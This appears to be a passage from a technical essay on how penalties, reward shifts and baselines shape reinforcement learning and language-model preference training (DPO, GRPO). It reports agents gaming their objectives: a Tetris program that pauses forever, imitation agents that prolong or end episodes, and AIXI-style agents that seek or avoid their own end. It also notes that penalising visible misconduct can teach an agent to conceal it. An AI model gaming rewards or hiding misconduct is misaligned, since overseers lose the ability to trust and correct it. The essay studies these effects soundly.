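This is possible in the loop example. If the potential of s stays at −2 and the state in the middle of the detour has a potential of −1.8 instead of 0, stepping back into s earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1.8 = 0, so it no longer carries a charge. Leaving by the exit still earns an extra 2, but starting the detour earns only 2 − 0.9 × 1.8 = 0.38. The returns are the same as with the charge: 5 for the tempting action, 6 for the exit and 2 for looping forever. A penalty of 2 on the tempting action is therefore exactly equivalent to a reward of 2 for leaving by the exit and 0.38 for starting the detour.

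The exit removes the temptation for good, so it gets the full 2. The detour only postpones the temptation by two steps, and a temptation two steps away still counts for 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the detour gets the remaining 0.38. The plain reward went wrong because it was the same for removing the temptation as for postponing it.

This scheme has two drawbacks. First, it may reward actions that aren't alternatives to the penalised one. For example, if the state in the middle of the detour had an exit of its own, the agent would get 1.8 for using it, although the tempting action isn't available there. Second, the designer has to know where each action leads in order to set the rewards, while a penalty requires only recognising the tempting action when the agent takes it. A designer without that knowledge could give the agent a reward of 2 at every step except when it takes the tempting action in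 s. Compared with the penalty, this adds the same total to every policy, but only if the agent can't end the task early.

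## What does an agent do when every option is penalised?

Suppose a designer penalises each of three available actions by 5. If a penalty on one action amounts to an equal reward for each of the others, then every action gets 10 instead of −5. This makes no difference to an agent that has to take one of the three. But if the agent can also leave and get 0, it will leave under the penalties and stay under the rewards. The two schemes agree again only if the designer counts leaving as one of the alternatives and rewards it too. Leaving then gets 5 for each of the three penalties, for a total of 15, which beats each action's 10 by the same margin as under the penalties.

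### Adding a constant to every reward

A *reward shift* adds the same constant k to every reward. If one course of action lasts T₁ steps and another lasts T₂, the shift adds kT₁ to the first return and kT₂ to the second, ignoring discounting. The comparison between them therefore changes by

k(T₁ − T₂)

so a positive shift favours the longer course and a negative shift favours the shorter one.

Suppose an agent can finish a job in twelve steps, each with a reward of −1, or take an exit immediately for −10. Finishing returns −12, so the agent takes the exit. If a designer then adds 2 to every reward, each step of the job has a reward of 1, so finishing returns 12 and the exit returns −8. Finishing goes from 2 behind the exit to 20 ahead, a change of 2 × (12 − 1) = 22. Adding only 0.2 to every reward would have reversed the order.

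With the original penalties of −1 per step and −10 for the exit, the agent quits whenever the job needs more than ten further steps. After the shift it never quits, however long the job is. It also prefers finishing in twenty steps to finishing in twelve, because each extra step adds 1 to its total reward.

The shift is harmless if every course of action lasts the same number of steps, as in a single choice among restaurants, or if the task can never end. In the second case, every policy gains k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ), which is 200 for a shift k of 2 and a discount factor γ of 0.99.

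In a task that can end, the designer can still make the shift harmless by continuing to pay the agent after it has left. In the example, the exit skips eleven steps:

| Scheme | Finish the job | Take the exit | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −12 | −10 | Exit |
| 2 added to every reward | 12 | −8 | Finish |
| 2 added to every reward, and 2 for each skipped step | 12 | 14 | Exit |

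With discounting, the designer has to add γk/(1 − γ) at every ending, including the successful one. For a shift of k = 2 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this is 198. The result is potential-based shaping with a potential of −200 in every state and 0 after the end. Few designers do this, so in most programs the rewards after an ending are zero only because the program stops adding them up.

### Agents that seek or avoid their own end

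*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) works out what this zero implies for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI can learn any computable environment, though no computer could run AIXI itself. The probabilities it gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. For example, it might give one observation a probability of 0.7 and the only other possible one 0.2. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a state that it can never leave and where the reward is always 0.

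Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that already knows its environment:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above 0.
- If rewards are always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever there is one.

The proofs use the fact that an action leading to certain death has a value of 0. If rewards range from 0 to 1, some other action is worth more than 0, so death is the worst outcome for the agent. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, all other actions are worth less than 0, and death becomes the best outcome. The designer can prevent this reversal by adding a death state to the model with its own reward, which then shifts with the others when the designer subtracts 1.

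*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that reading the missing probability as death is only an interpretation. The point about zero doesn't depend on that interpretation, because any agent whose return stops accumulating at some point treats whatever comes afterwards as worth 0.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, because an agent that wants to stop existing would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of making itself more intelligent. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk. A simpler problem is that an agent penalised at every step has no reason to do any work before it destroys itself.

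An agent that has to learn about its environment may not realise that there is a way out. It can't learn from its own death, and each time it survives a risk it becomes more confident that there was no risk. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the path it takes, goes to zero whatever the true chance is. AIXI may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. So whether a penalised agent seeks an exit depends on its beliefs about exits as well as on the sign of its rewards.

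### Imitation learning

The same problem occurs in trained agents. In one kind of imitation learning, a network called the *discriminator* estimates the probability D that each of the agent's steps came from an expert's demonstrations. The agent's reward rises with D. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues compared three common formulas for this reward. The table gives their values, using base-10 logarithms.

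| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.00 | Always positive |
| log D | −1.00 | −0.30 | −0.05 | Always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | Either |

All three give higher rewards to steps that look more like the expert's. They rank the steps in the same order, so in a single choice it wouldn't matter which one the designer used. But over an episode it does matter, because ending the episode is worth 0 by default. The first rewards the agent for every step it stays in the task, which encourages it to prolong the episode (a *survival bias*), while the second penalises every step, which encourages it to end the episode early (a *termination bias*).

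Kostrikov and colleagues show what the survival bias does in an example with three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent goes to the second state, back to the first, to the second again, and only then to the goal. The step back earns nothing, because the expert never takes it. But the agent takes the first step twice, at about 0.3 each time, and still gets about 0.477 for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path returns

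0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77

and the path with the loop returns

0.3 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

so the reward for imitating the expert is higher for an agent that doesn't. For the direct path to win, the first step would have to be worth less than about 2% of the last one, because a delay of two steps costs the agent only 2% of the goal reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues saw both the benefit and the cost of this bias in their experiments. In one, they trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for staying upright, with the discriminator fixed at 0.5 for every step. The agent therefore got the same positive reward whatever it did and no information from the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's demonstrations directly. A researcher who saw only the score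 might have concluded that the agent had learned something from the expert, when it had only learned to avoid ending the episode.

The second set of tasks used a simulated robot arm and three blocks. The arm had to reach a particular block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual reality headsets provided the expert demonstrations. The expert was trying to finish the task, but the always-positive formula rewarded the agent for not finishing it. An agent trained with this formula completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour, even with 600 demonstrations.

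The third formula doesn't solve the problem, although its rewards can have either sign. An untrained agent behaves nothing like the expert, so D is low and nearly all of the agent's early rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues say that such agents often end episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert.

They stop assigning the end of an episode a value of 0. Instead, they add a marker to the state that shows whether the episode is over, and the discriminator scores that state like any other. The finished state earns a high reward if the expert usually finishes quickly, because finishing then looks like expert behaviour, and a low reward if the expert stays upright while the agent keeps falling over. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. Training was much less stable when they added the whole future value of the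 finished state all at once, using the formula γr/(1 − γ).

This works because the demonstrations contain information about when to stop. A designer who writes penalties by hand has no such data, so they have to set the value of stopping themselves.

### Waiting instead of losing

An agent that can't leave may be able to wait. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program that plays old Nintendo games. It takes a recording of a person playing, looks for numbers in the game's memory that tend to go up, and searches for button presses that raise them. According to the gaming site Super Luigi Bros, it failed completely at Tetris. It stacked bricks almost at random, because that was the easiest way to get points. When the screen had filled up, it paused the game and left it paused, because it would have lost as soon as it unpaused.

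Murphy's program searches ahead and doesn't learn from penalties, but a reinforcement learning agent would have the same incentive to pause. Suppose losing gives −10, a paused step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. Losing now returns −10, and losing after 100 paused steps returns about −3.7. Pausing forever returns 0, so the agent never unpauses.

The designer could penalise pausing. Delaying the loss by one more step makes it 1% smaller, a gain of 0.1 here, so a penalty of more than 0.1 per paused step makes it better to lose at once. A reward shift can accidentally have the same effect. If the designer subtracts 0.2 from every reward in the game, pausing forever gives a return of −20 and losing gives −10.2, so the agent loses at once. Neither change makes the agent better at Tetris, because by then every position it can reach is a losing one.

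Waiting is sometimes useful. When the same program played Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames while it searched for a plan that looked good, then unpaused and killed three monsters in quick succession. A penalty large enough to end the pause in Tetris might have kept it from finding that plan.

### Why untried actions look good

In the cases so far, the shift has changed which course of action is best. It can also change what the agent learns even when the best action stays the same.

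When all three restaurants have queues, the rewards are −4 for A, −8 for B and −1 for C. The agent starts with an estimate of 0 for each, always goes to the restaurant with the highest estimate, and breaks ties alphabetically. After each visit, it moves its estimate for that restaurant halfway to the reward. It goes to A first, and its estimate for A falls to −2. B and C are still at 0, so it tries B, whose estimate falls to −4, and then C, whose estimate falls to −0.5. From then on C has the highest estimate, so the agent keeps going there.

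Adding 10 to each reward gives 6, 2 and 9. The agent goes to A and raises its estimate to 3. Its estimates for B and C are still 0, so it goes back to A every day and never finds out that C is better. C is still the best restaurant, by the same margins as before. The agent behaves differently because its starting estimate of 0, which was higher than all the original rewards, is lower than all the new ones.

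In practice, agents usually try some actions at random, so they wouldn't stay at A forever. But the example shows why penalising every option leads an agent to try whatever it hasn't tried yet. This helps the agent find C, but it also means the agent goes once to B, the worst restaurant in town.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, studied this effect in neural networks. Adding b to every reward changes the true value of every action by b/(1 − γ) in an endless task, but a new network's estimates start near 0 with or without the shift. So the shift has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and starting all the estimates b/(1 − γ) lower. With a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 0.5 from every reward is like starting the estimates 50 higher. Wiewiora proved a similar equivalence for learners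 that use tables. The extension to networks assumes that a network's estimates stay near 0 for situations very unlike those it has seen, which Sun and colleagues call a mild assumption.

They tested the idea in several ways:

- In a maze with a reward only at the far corner, a negative shift helped the agent find the goal faster than a standard method that rewards rarely visited places.
- In a car-driving task and four navigation tasks, subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved DQN, a widely used algorithm that estimates values with a neural network.
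- In learning from a fixed set of recordings, where the agent can't test its guesses, a positive shift helped and a negative one hurt in every experiment.

Surprisingly, adding a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for unfamiliar situations, made DQN perform worse in the car-driving and navigation tasks. The bonus starts near 1 everywhere and shrinks as situations become familiar, so at first it works as a positive shift. The agent can collect the bonus only in places it visits, so places it has already visited look better than new ones. When Sun and colleagues subtracted 1 or 1.5 from the bonus so that it was always negative, it became a penalty that grew with familiarity, and the agent explored better than plain DQN.

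Sun and colleagues say that a shift doesn't change the optimal policy, but their argument relies on summing rewards over an infinite future. A negative shift causes no trouble in a maze where the goal is the only way out, because a penalty on each step just gives the agent another reason to hurry. Suppose, though, that a pit next to the start also ends the episode, and that the goal is twenty steps away and gives a reward of 1. Without the shift, the discounted return is about 0.83 for the goal and 0 for the pit. If the designer subtracts 0.5 from every reward to encourage exploration, the returns become about −8.3 for the goal and −0.5 for the pit. The agent would explore more widely at first, but would then learn to jump into the pit.

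### Subtracting the average

One way to limit the influence of the rewards' overall level on learning is to remove that level. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) had the agent keep a running estimate of its average reward and subtract it from each reward it received. The paper focuses on tasks that never end, where adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

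In one of their examples, an agent cycles through three states and gets a reward of 3 on one of the three steps, so its average reward is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Nearly all of each value is a shared 100 that doesn't affect which state is better. An agent whose estimates start at 0 has to learn that 100 separately for each state, and a small error in doing so can hide the differences between the states' values. After centering, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

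Naik and colleagues' main experiment used a set of servers and a queue of jobs with different priorities. The agent accepted or rejected each job and earned 1, 2, 4 or 8 for those it accepted. They made five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, and subtracted the constant again when they compared the results. Standard Q-learning learned at very different rates in the five versions, while Q-learning with centering behaved much the same in all of them. Centering also kept the learned values small. With a discount factor of 0.999, they were typically about 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it.

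*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering with several modern algorithms. Centering removed much of the common constant, but not all of it. In simulated robot tasks, the average improvement ranged from about 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm. These improvements support the claim that the level of rewards matters in practice.

Centring subtracts the agent's average reward from each reward it receives. If an agent has been averaging −6 per step and receives −4, the centred reward is 2, so a milder penalty than usual has the effect of a reward. This is close to reducing penalties to rewards for the alternatives, except that centring compares the penalty with the agent's usual reward and not with any particular alternative.

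Naik and colleagues warn against using their method in tasks that end. If an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, centering turns all the rewards into 0, so it no longer matters whether the agent reaches the goal. In the twelve-step job, an agent whose average reward was −1 would count each step as 0 and the exit as −9. It would therefore finish the job, even though leaving was better under the original rewards.

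### Setting the price of leaving

A designer who penalises every option has to decide how large the exit penalty should be, and the penalty for each step is a natural unit for measuring it. In the twelve-step job, an exit penalty of 10 makes the agent willing to work for up to ten more steps to avoid exiting. If the designer wants it to finish forty-step jobs, the exit penalty has to be more than 40, but then the agent will also work for up to forty steps on a job that it could have abandoned at once. The same issue arises in scoring a model that may decline to answer a question. Waiting needs a penalty too. If a paused step has no penalty and finishing the job earns no reward, the agent prefers waiting forever to either finishing or exiting.

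Untried actions are harder to penalise selectively, because the agent's starting estimates apply to good and bad ones alike. Suppose the designer wants to keep the agent away from B, and so sets the starting estimate for all three restaurants to −10. The agent goes to A, and its estimate for A rises to −7. That is better than −10, so the agent stays at A. It avoids B but also never finds C. Starting C at 0 and the others at −10 would send the agent straight to C, but the designer would need to know which restaurant is which before training.

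## Where does the probability taken from a penalised action go?

The agents in the previous examples estimated what each restaurant was worth and went to the best one. Many other agents, including language models, learn a probability for each action directly. Probabilities add up to 1, so if a penalty makes restaurant A less likely, B and C together must become more likely by the same amount. The training rule determines how B and C share that increase, so choosing a training rule settles the Which Alternatives question in practice, even if the designer never considered it.

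### A single update

Suppose the agent keeps a score z for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* formula, where exp(z) is e raised to the power z:

π(i) = exp(z(i)) / [sum of exp(z(j)) over all actions j]

A *policy-gradient* method takes an action a, observes the reward r, and changes the scores in the direction that raises log π(a) fastest, by an amount proportional to r. The formula implies that log π(a) equals z(a) minus the log of the sum. Raising z(a) slightly therefore increases log π(a) at a rate of 1 − π(a), and raising any other score z(i) reduces it at a rate of π(i). With a step size of α, the update is

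change in z(a) = α · r · (1 − π(a))

change in z(i) = −α · r · π(i), for every other action i

If r is negative, the score of the penalised action falls, and every other score rises in proportion to that action's own current probability.

Suppose the agent goes to A 50% of the time, to B 40% and to C 10%. It goes to A and gets a penalty of 1, and the step size is 1.

| | A (crowded) | B (very crowded) | C (empty) |
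|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Change in score | −0.50 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Probability after | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.11 |

A's probability falls by 0.20, and B's rises by 0.19. B gains more than C because it was already more likely, which helps it in two ways. Its score rises four times as much as C's, and the same rise in score adds more probability to a likely action than to an unlikely one. B's queue has no effect, because the update uses only the penalty and the current probabilities.

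A reward for one restaurant, by contrast, takes probability from all the others, including any that the designer would have liked better. If the agent goes to B and gets a reward of 1, the probability of B rises to 0.65, while A falls to 0.27 and C to 0.08. A reward for going to C would raise C to 0.30 and lower both A and B, as the designer wants, but the agent goes to C only one time in ten.

### The same average from different updates

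In a single choice, a penalty of 1 on A is equivalent to a reward of 1 for each of B and C. The table gives the changes to the scores of A, B and C, in that order, after each possible visit.

| Restaurant visited | How often | Penalty on A | Rewards for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | −0.5, +0.4, +0.1 | No change |
| B | 40% | No change | −0.5, +0.6, −0.1 |
| C | 10% | No change | −0.5, −0.4, +0.9 |
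| Average | | −0.25, +0.20, +0.05 | −0.25, +0.20, +0.05 |

The averages are always equal. The average change in the score of action i is α · π(i) times the difference between its reward and the agent's average reward. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change that difference, so the reduction holds exactly for the average update.

But the agent updates one visit at a time, and the individual updates are very different under the two schemes. With penalties, the agent stops learning once it stops going to A. With rewards, it keeps learning at every meal, because each reward makes the restaurant it has just visited more likely. Once A is gone, these changes average out to zero, but a chance run of visits to B can still make the agent stop going to C.

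Most policy-gradient methods subtract a number from the reward before each update. This *gradient baseline* is usually an estimate of the average return. It changes individual updates but not the average update, because it shifts every reward equally. The penalty scheme has rewards of −1, 0 and 0 for A, B and C. Subtracting a baseline of −1 turns these into 0, 1 and 1, the same as in the scheme that rewards the alternatives. Subtracting the agent's average reward of −0.5 turns them into −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the agent learns from a penalty at A and from rewards at B and C. A designer can therefore specify a penalty that the algorithm turns partly or wholly into rewards for the alternatives.

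Baselines are usually used to make updates less noisy, but *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that they can also affect which action the agent settles on. In its experiment, an agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting with an 88% chance of taking the worst action and less than a 1% chance of taking the best. The agent learned by the *natural* policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so that rare actions have large effects. Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that give equally noisy updates, one 0.5 above the least noisy baseline and one 0.5 below it. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some runs with the lower one settled on the action worth 0.7, as did some with the least noisy baseline.

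With a low baseline, even a mediocre result counts as a reward, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat its last action. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. A high baseline makes more results count as penalties, so the agent moves away from its last action, much as an agent penalised everywhere tries whatever it hasn't tried yet. Chung and colleagues proved that an agent with a fixed negative baseline, choosing between actions worth 1 and 0, may choose the worse action forever. When they simulated this with a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse action, depending on the step size.

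The proof of this trap is specific to the natural policy gradient, and the same work has a more favourable result for the ordinary policy gradient. A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), similarly finds that using the expected return as the baseline leads the natural policy gradient to the best policy because it makes the updates less aggressive. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline.

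### What the best policy would look like

The large share that B gets comes from the update rule, not from the penalty itself. To see this, we can work out the best policy exactly for an objective that designers often use with language models. It gives the agent its expected reward, minus a charge for departing from a reference policy, which is usually the model before training:

[sum of π(i) · r(i)] − β · [sum of π(i) · log(π(i) / π_ref(i))]

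The number β sets the size of the charge. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, so r(i) − β · log(π(i) / π_ref(i)) must be the same for every action. It follows that π(i) is proportional to

π_ref(i) · exp(r(i) / β)

B and C have the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and B stays exactly four times as likely as C. With β = 1, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.27, 0.58 and 0.15. B gets 80% of what A loses, compared with 95% after the single update. Rewarding B and C instead of penalising A gives the same policy, because it multiplies all three terms by exp(1/β), and that factor cancels when the terms are normalised.

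The gap between the optimum and the updates grows with training. Suppose there is no reference policy and the agent follows the average update in very small steps until it goes to A only 5% of the time. It then goes to B about 89% of the time and to C about 6%, so C is less likely than it was at the start. A policy that kept B and C in their original ratio would go to B 76% of the time and to C 19%. Both versions favour what was already likely, and neither takes account of B's queue, but the reference policy stops the penalty on A from making C less likely.

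### Penalising something the agent rarely does

A penalty can also take probability from unpenalised actions in a single update. Suppose the agent now goes to B 70% of the time, to C 25% and to A 5%. The table shows that update after a penalty of 1, again with a step size of 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| After a penalty for going to B | 6% | 58% | 36% |
| After a penalty for going to A | 1% | 81% | 18% |

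A penalty on B, the likely action, raises the probability of the other two. A penalty on A, the unlikely one, moves 4 percentage points from A and 7 from C to B. For small steps, an unpenalised action loses probability whenever its own probability plus that of the penalised action is less than the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. Here C and A add up to 0.30 and the squares to 0.555, so C loses probability. This effect is worst when the agent strongly favours one action and the penalty falls on an action it hardly ever takes.

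Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that under such an update the penalised option always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains. The remaining options can gain or lose. If all the options start out equally likely, the unpenalised ones share the gain equally, but a language model choosing its next word usually has a few likely candidates and tens of thousands of unlikely ones.

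They looked for the effect in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common way to train language models on human preferences. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and increases the gap between their log-probabilities. Because only the gap counts, both answers can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster.

Ren and Sutherland trained models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, taken from fixed datasets and written by people or other models. Over training, both kinds of answer became less likely, as did rephrasings of them, answers to other questions and random strings of words. To find out where the probability had gone, they looked at the words the model ranked highest at each position. The log-likelihood of that sequence rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the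 data, faster than that of the preferred answers had risen when the models learned to imitate them. But the words a model ranks highest don't necessarily make a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why models trained this way sometimes repeat themselves.

Their remedy was to train the model, before DPO, to produce the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones. This made the rejected answers more likely, so DPO no longer penalised answers the model would hardly ever have written. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than an ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

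### When "No" loses to "Yes"

In the restaurant example, DPO couldn't make the preferred option less likely. If the designer prefers C to A, the update raises C's score, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged, so C's probability must rise. This holds because each restaurant's score can change separately. In a language model, the scores of different words depend on mostly the same parameters, so training on one word affects the scores of others.

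In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied *likelihood displacement*, their term for cases in which the preferred answer still becomes less likely. They used DPO to train models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

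| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The shift in the first row is harmless because the model's answer is still yes. In the other rows, a model trained to prefer one word to another with a similar meaning became more likely to give the opposite answer.

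The explanation lies in how a language model scores words. It represents each word by a list of numbers, a *vector*, and scores the word by how well its vector matches a vector for the context. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of the difference between the two words' vectors. Suppose that "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−3, 2), where the first number measures how negative the word is. These numbers are invented, and real vectors have thousands of entries. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), because their shared negativity cancels. To find how much a move of (0, 2) changes a word's score, we multiply each entry of the word's vector by the matching entry of (0, 2) and add the results. The score of "Never" falls by 2 and that of "No" rises by 2, but that of "Yes" rises by 4, although the training was supposed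 to favour "No".

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models better at refusing unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and the researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals, using a separate scoring model to break ties. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After DPO, one model's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and the other's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing. The models weren't also being trained to be more helpful, so the fall wasn't the result of a trade-off between refusing and helping.

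A pair of two refusals contains no information about whether refusing is better than complying. It penalises one refusal relative to the other, and the probability can go to an answer outside the pair. The penalised refusals don't fully explain the fall, though, because Razin and colleagues found a similar one when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals. In both kinds of pair, the two answers are similar to each other.

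To find such pairs, the researchers measured how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were. This measure predicted the damage well. On one standard dataset, the more similar the paired answers in a group of 512 pairs, the more probability the preferred answers lost. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the fall in refusals, and raised the refusal rate more than another common remedy, which adds a direct reward for imitating the preferred answer. Pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the least similar answers, and in those pairs the penalty fell on the non-refusal.

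### When penalties alone worked

Despite these results, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that a language model could improve at mathematics from penalties alone. They had the model write eight answers to each of 7,500 problems and checked them automatically, giving 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. One version of the training used only the correct answers, and therefore only rewards, while another used only the wrong answers, and therefore only penalties. They compared these with methods that use both, including GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and subtracts their average reward as a gradient baseline.

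The table shows the percentage of test problems that their 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder contest with 30 problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
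| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with rewards scaled to 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

With penalties alone, the model did nearly as well on its first attempt at MATH as with GRPO, although it never learned from a correct answer. It also solved at least as many problems over 256 attempts as before training. With rewards alone, it improved on its first attempt but solved fewer problems over 256 attempts than before training. We would expect this, because a reward for one correct solution takes probability from all other solutions, including correct ones, while a penalty on a wrong solution gives probability to whatever else the model was likely to write. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are weaker evidence, because the gain from penalties is only two problems.

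The contrast was sharper in a second model, which solved 94.5% of the MATH problems at the first attempt in its "thinking" mode. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode turned off. Penalties alone brought it to 94.0%, but rewards alone didn't improve it at all. The model already had the ability, and Zhu and colleagues argue that penalties uncovered it by removing mistakes, whereas rewards strengthened whatever the model was doing most.

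In the version with penalties only, Zhu and colleagues had to switch off the gradient baseline, which subtracts the average reward. Every answer the model learned from had a reward of −1, so the average was also −1. Subtracting it would have turned every penalty into 0, and the model would have learned nothing.

### Why the results conflict

One difference between the two experiments is who wrote the answers. The model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment wrote new ones throughout training, so most of the penalties fell on answers it was likely to write, as when the agent that usually goes to B is penalised for going there. Ren and Sutherland's models learned from a fixed set of answers by other writers. An agent that goes to A on one visit in twenty is rarely penalised for A, the penalty that drives it towards B, but if it learns from a record of where someone else had lunch, it may get that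 penalty repeatedly.

It doesn't follow that a model's own answers are always safer. Razin and colleagues' models had written both answers in each pair, though only once, before training began. With rewards, relying on the agent's own choices can make things worse. Chung and colleagues found that a bad update makes the agent choose badly, which leads to more bad updates. They also found that making sure the agent keeps trying every action stops this cycle.

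A more important difference, I would expect a sceptic to say, is what the models were likely to do instead.

Zhu and colleagues' first model could already solve 97% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so a correct solution was usually among the answers that could gain probability. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if nearly all the probability lies on a few candidates for the next word, penalising one of them moves most of the probability it loses to the others. If those are good, the penalty helps. The models that Razin and colleagues trained to refuse already complied with some unsafe requests, so compliance was among the likely substitutes. Similarly, if a designer penalises the visible signs of misconduct, a likely substitute is the same misconduct without the signs, so the agent can learn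 to conceal it.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment also kept checking the model's new answers. When a penalty moved the model from one wrong answer to another, the model would sooner or later write the new one and get a penalty for that too. In the restaurant example, suppose the designer also penalises B by 1. After the visit to A, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11. A visit to B then changes them to 0.44, 0.43 and 0.13. Most of the probability B lost has gone back to A, but C has gained both times, and on average it continues to gain until the agent goes there nearly every time. Nothing similar happened in the refusal experiment, because it used fixed pairs that didn't change when the model began to comply.

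Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they trained with penalties alone for hundreds of steps. Adding the correct answers back at a tenth of their usual weight prevented the decline. Their result therefore supports using penalties as a large part of training, or as a first stage, more than using them alone. They also tested only Qwen models, which are known to be strong at mathematics. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applied the same design to three kinds of model, all of them Qwen models or built on one.

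### Penalties on nearly correct answers

Penalties can make correct answers less likely even with automatic checking and fresh answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the penalties in GRPO sometimes have this effect, or leave correct answers barely more likely after training. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends this finding to models that use search tools. According to its analysis, the harm is greatest when the wrong answers are unlikely or resemble the correct ones. Ren and Sutherland, and Razin and colleagues, had identified the same conditions for DPO.

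Resemblance matters partly because every word in a wrong answer gets the same penalty. If a solution has nine sound steps and a mistake in the tenth, the penalty also falls on those nine, which a correct solution may need. Yet *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. These points can both be true, because a near miss contains more information about where the mistake lies, but a penalty on the whole answer uses that information badly.

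Papers from 2026 agree that penalising unlikely words concentrates probability on the likely ones, but disagree on whether to prevent it. *SPS* (2026) treats the concentration as a threat to exploration, since a model that always writes the same answer can't discover a better one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the penalty once a rejected answer has become very unlikely. At that point, a further penalty teaches the model little about which answer is better but can still move probability to the wrong outputs.

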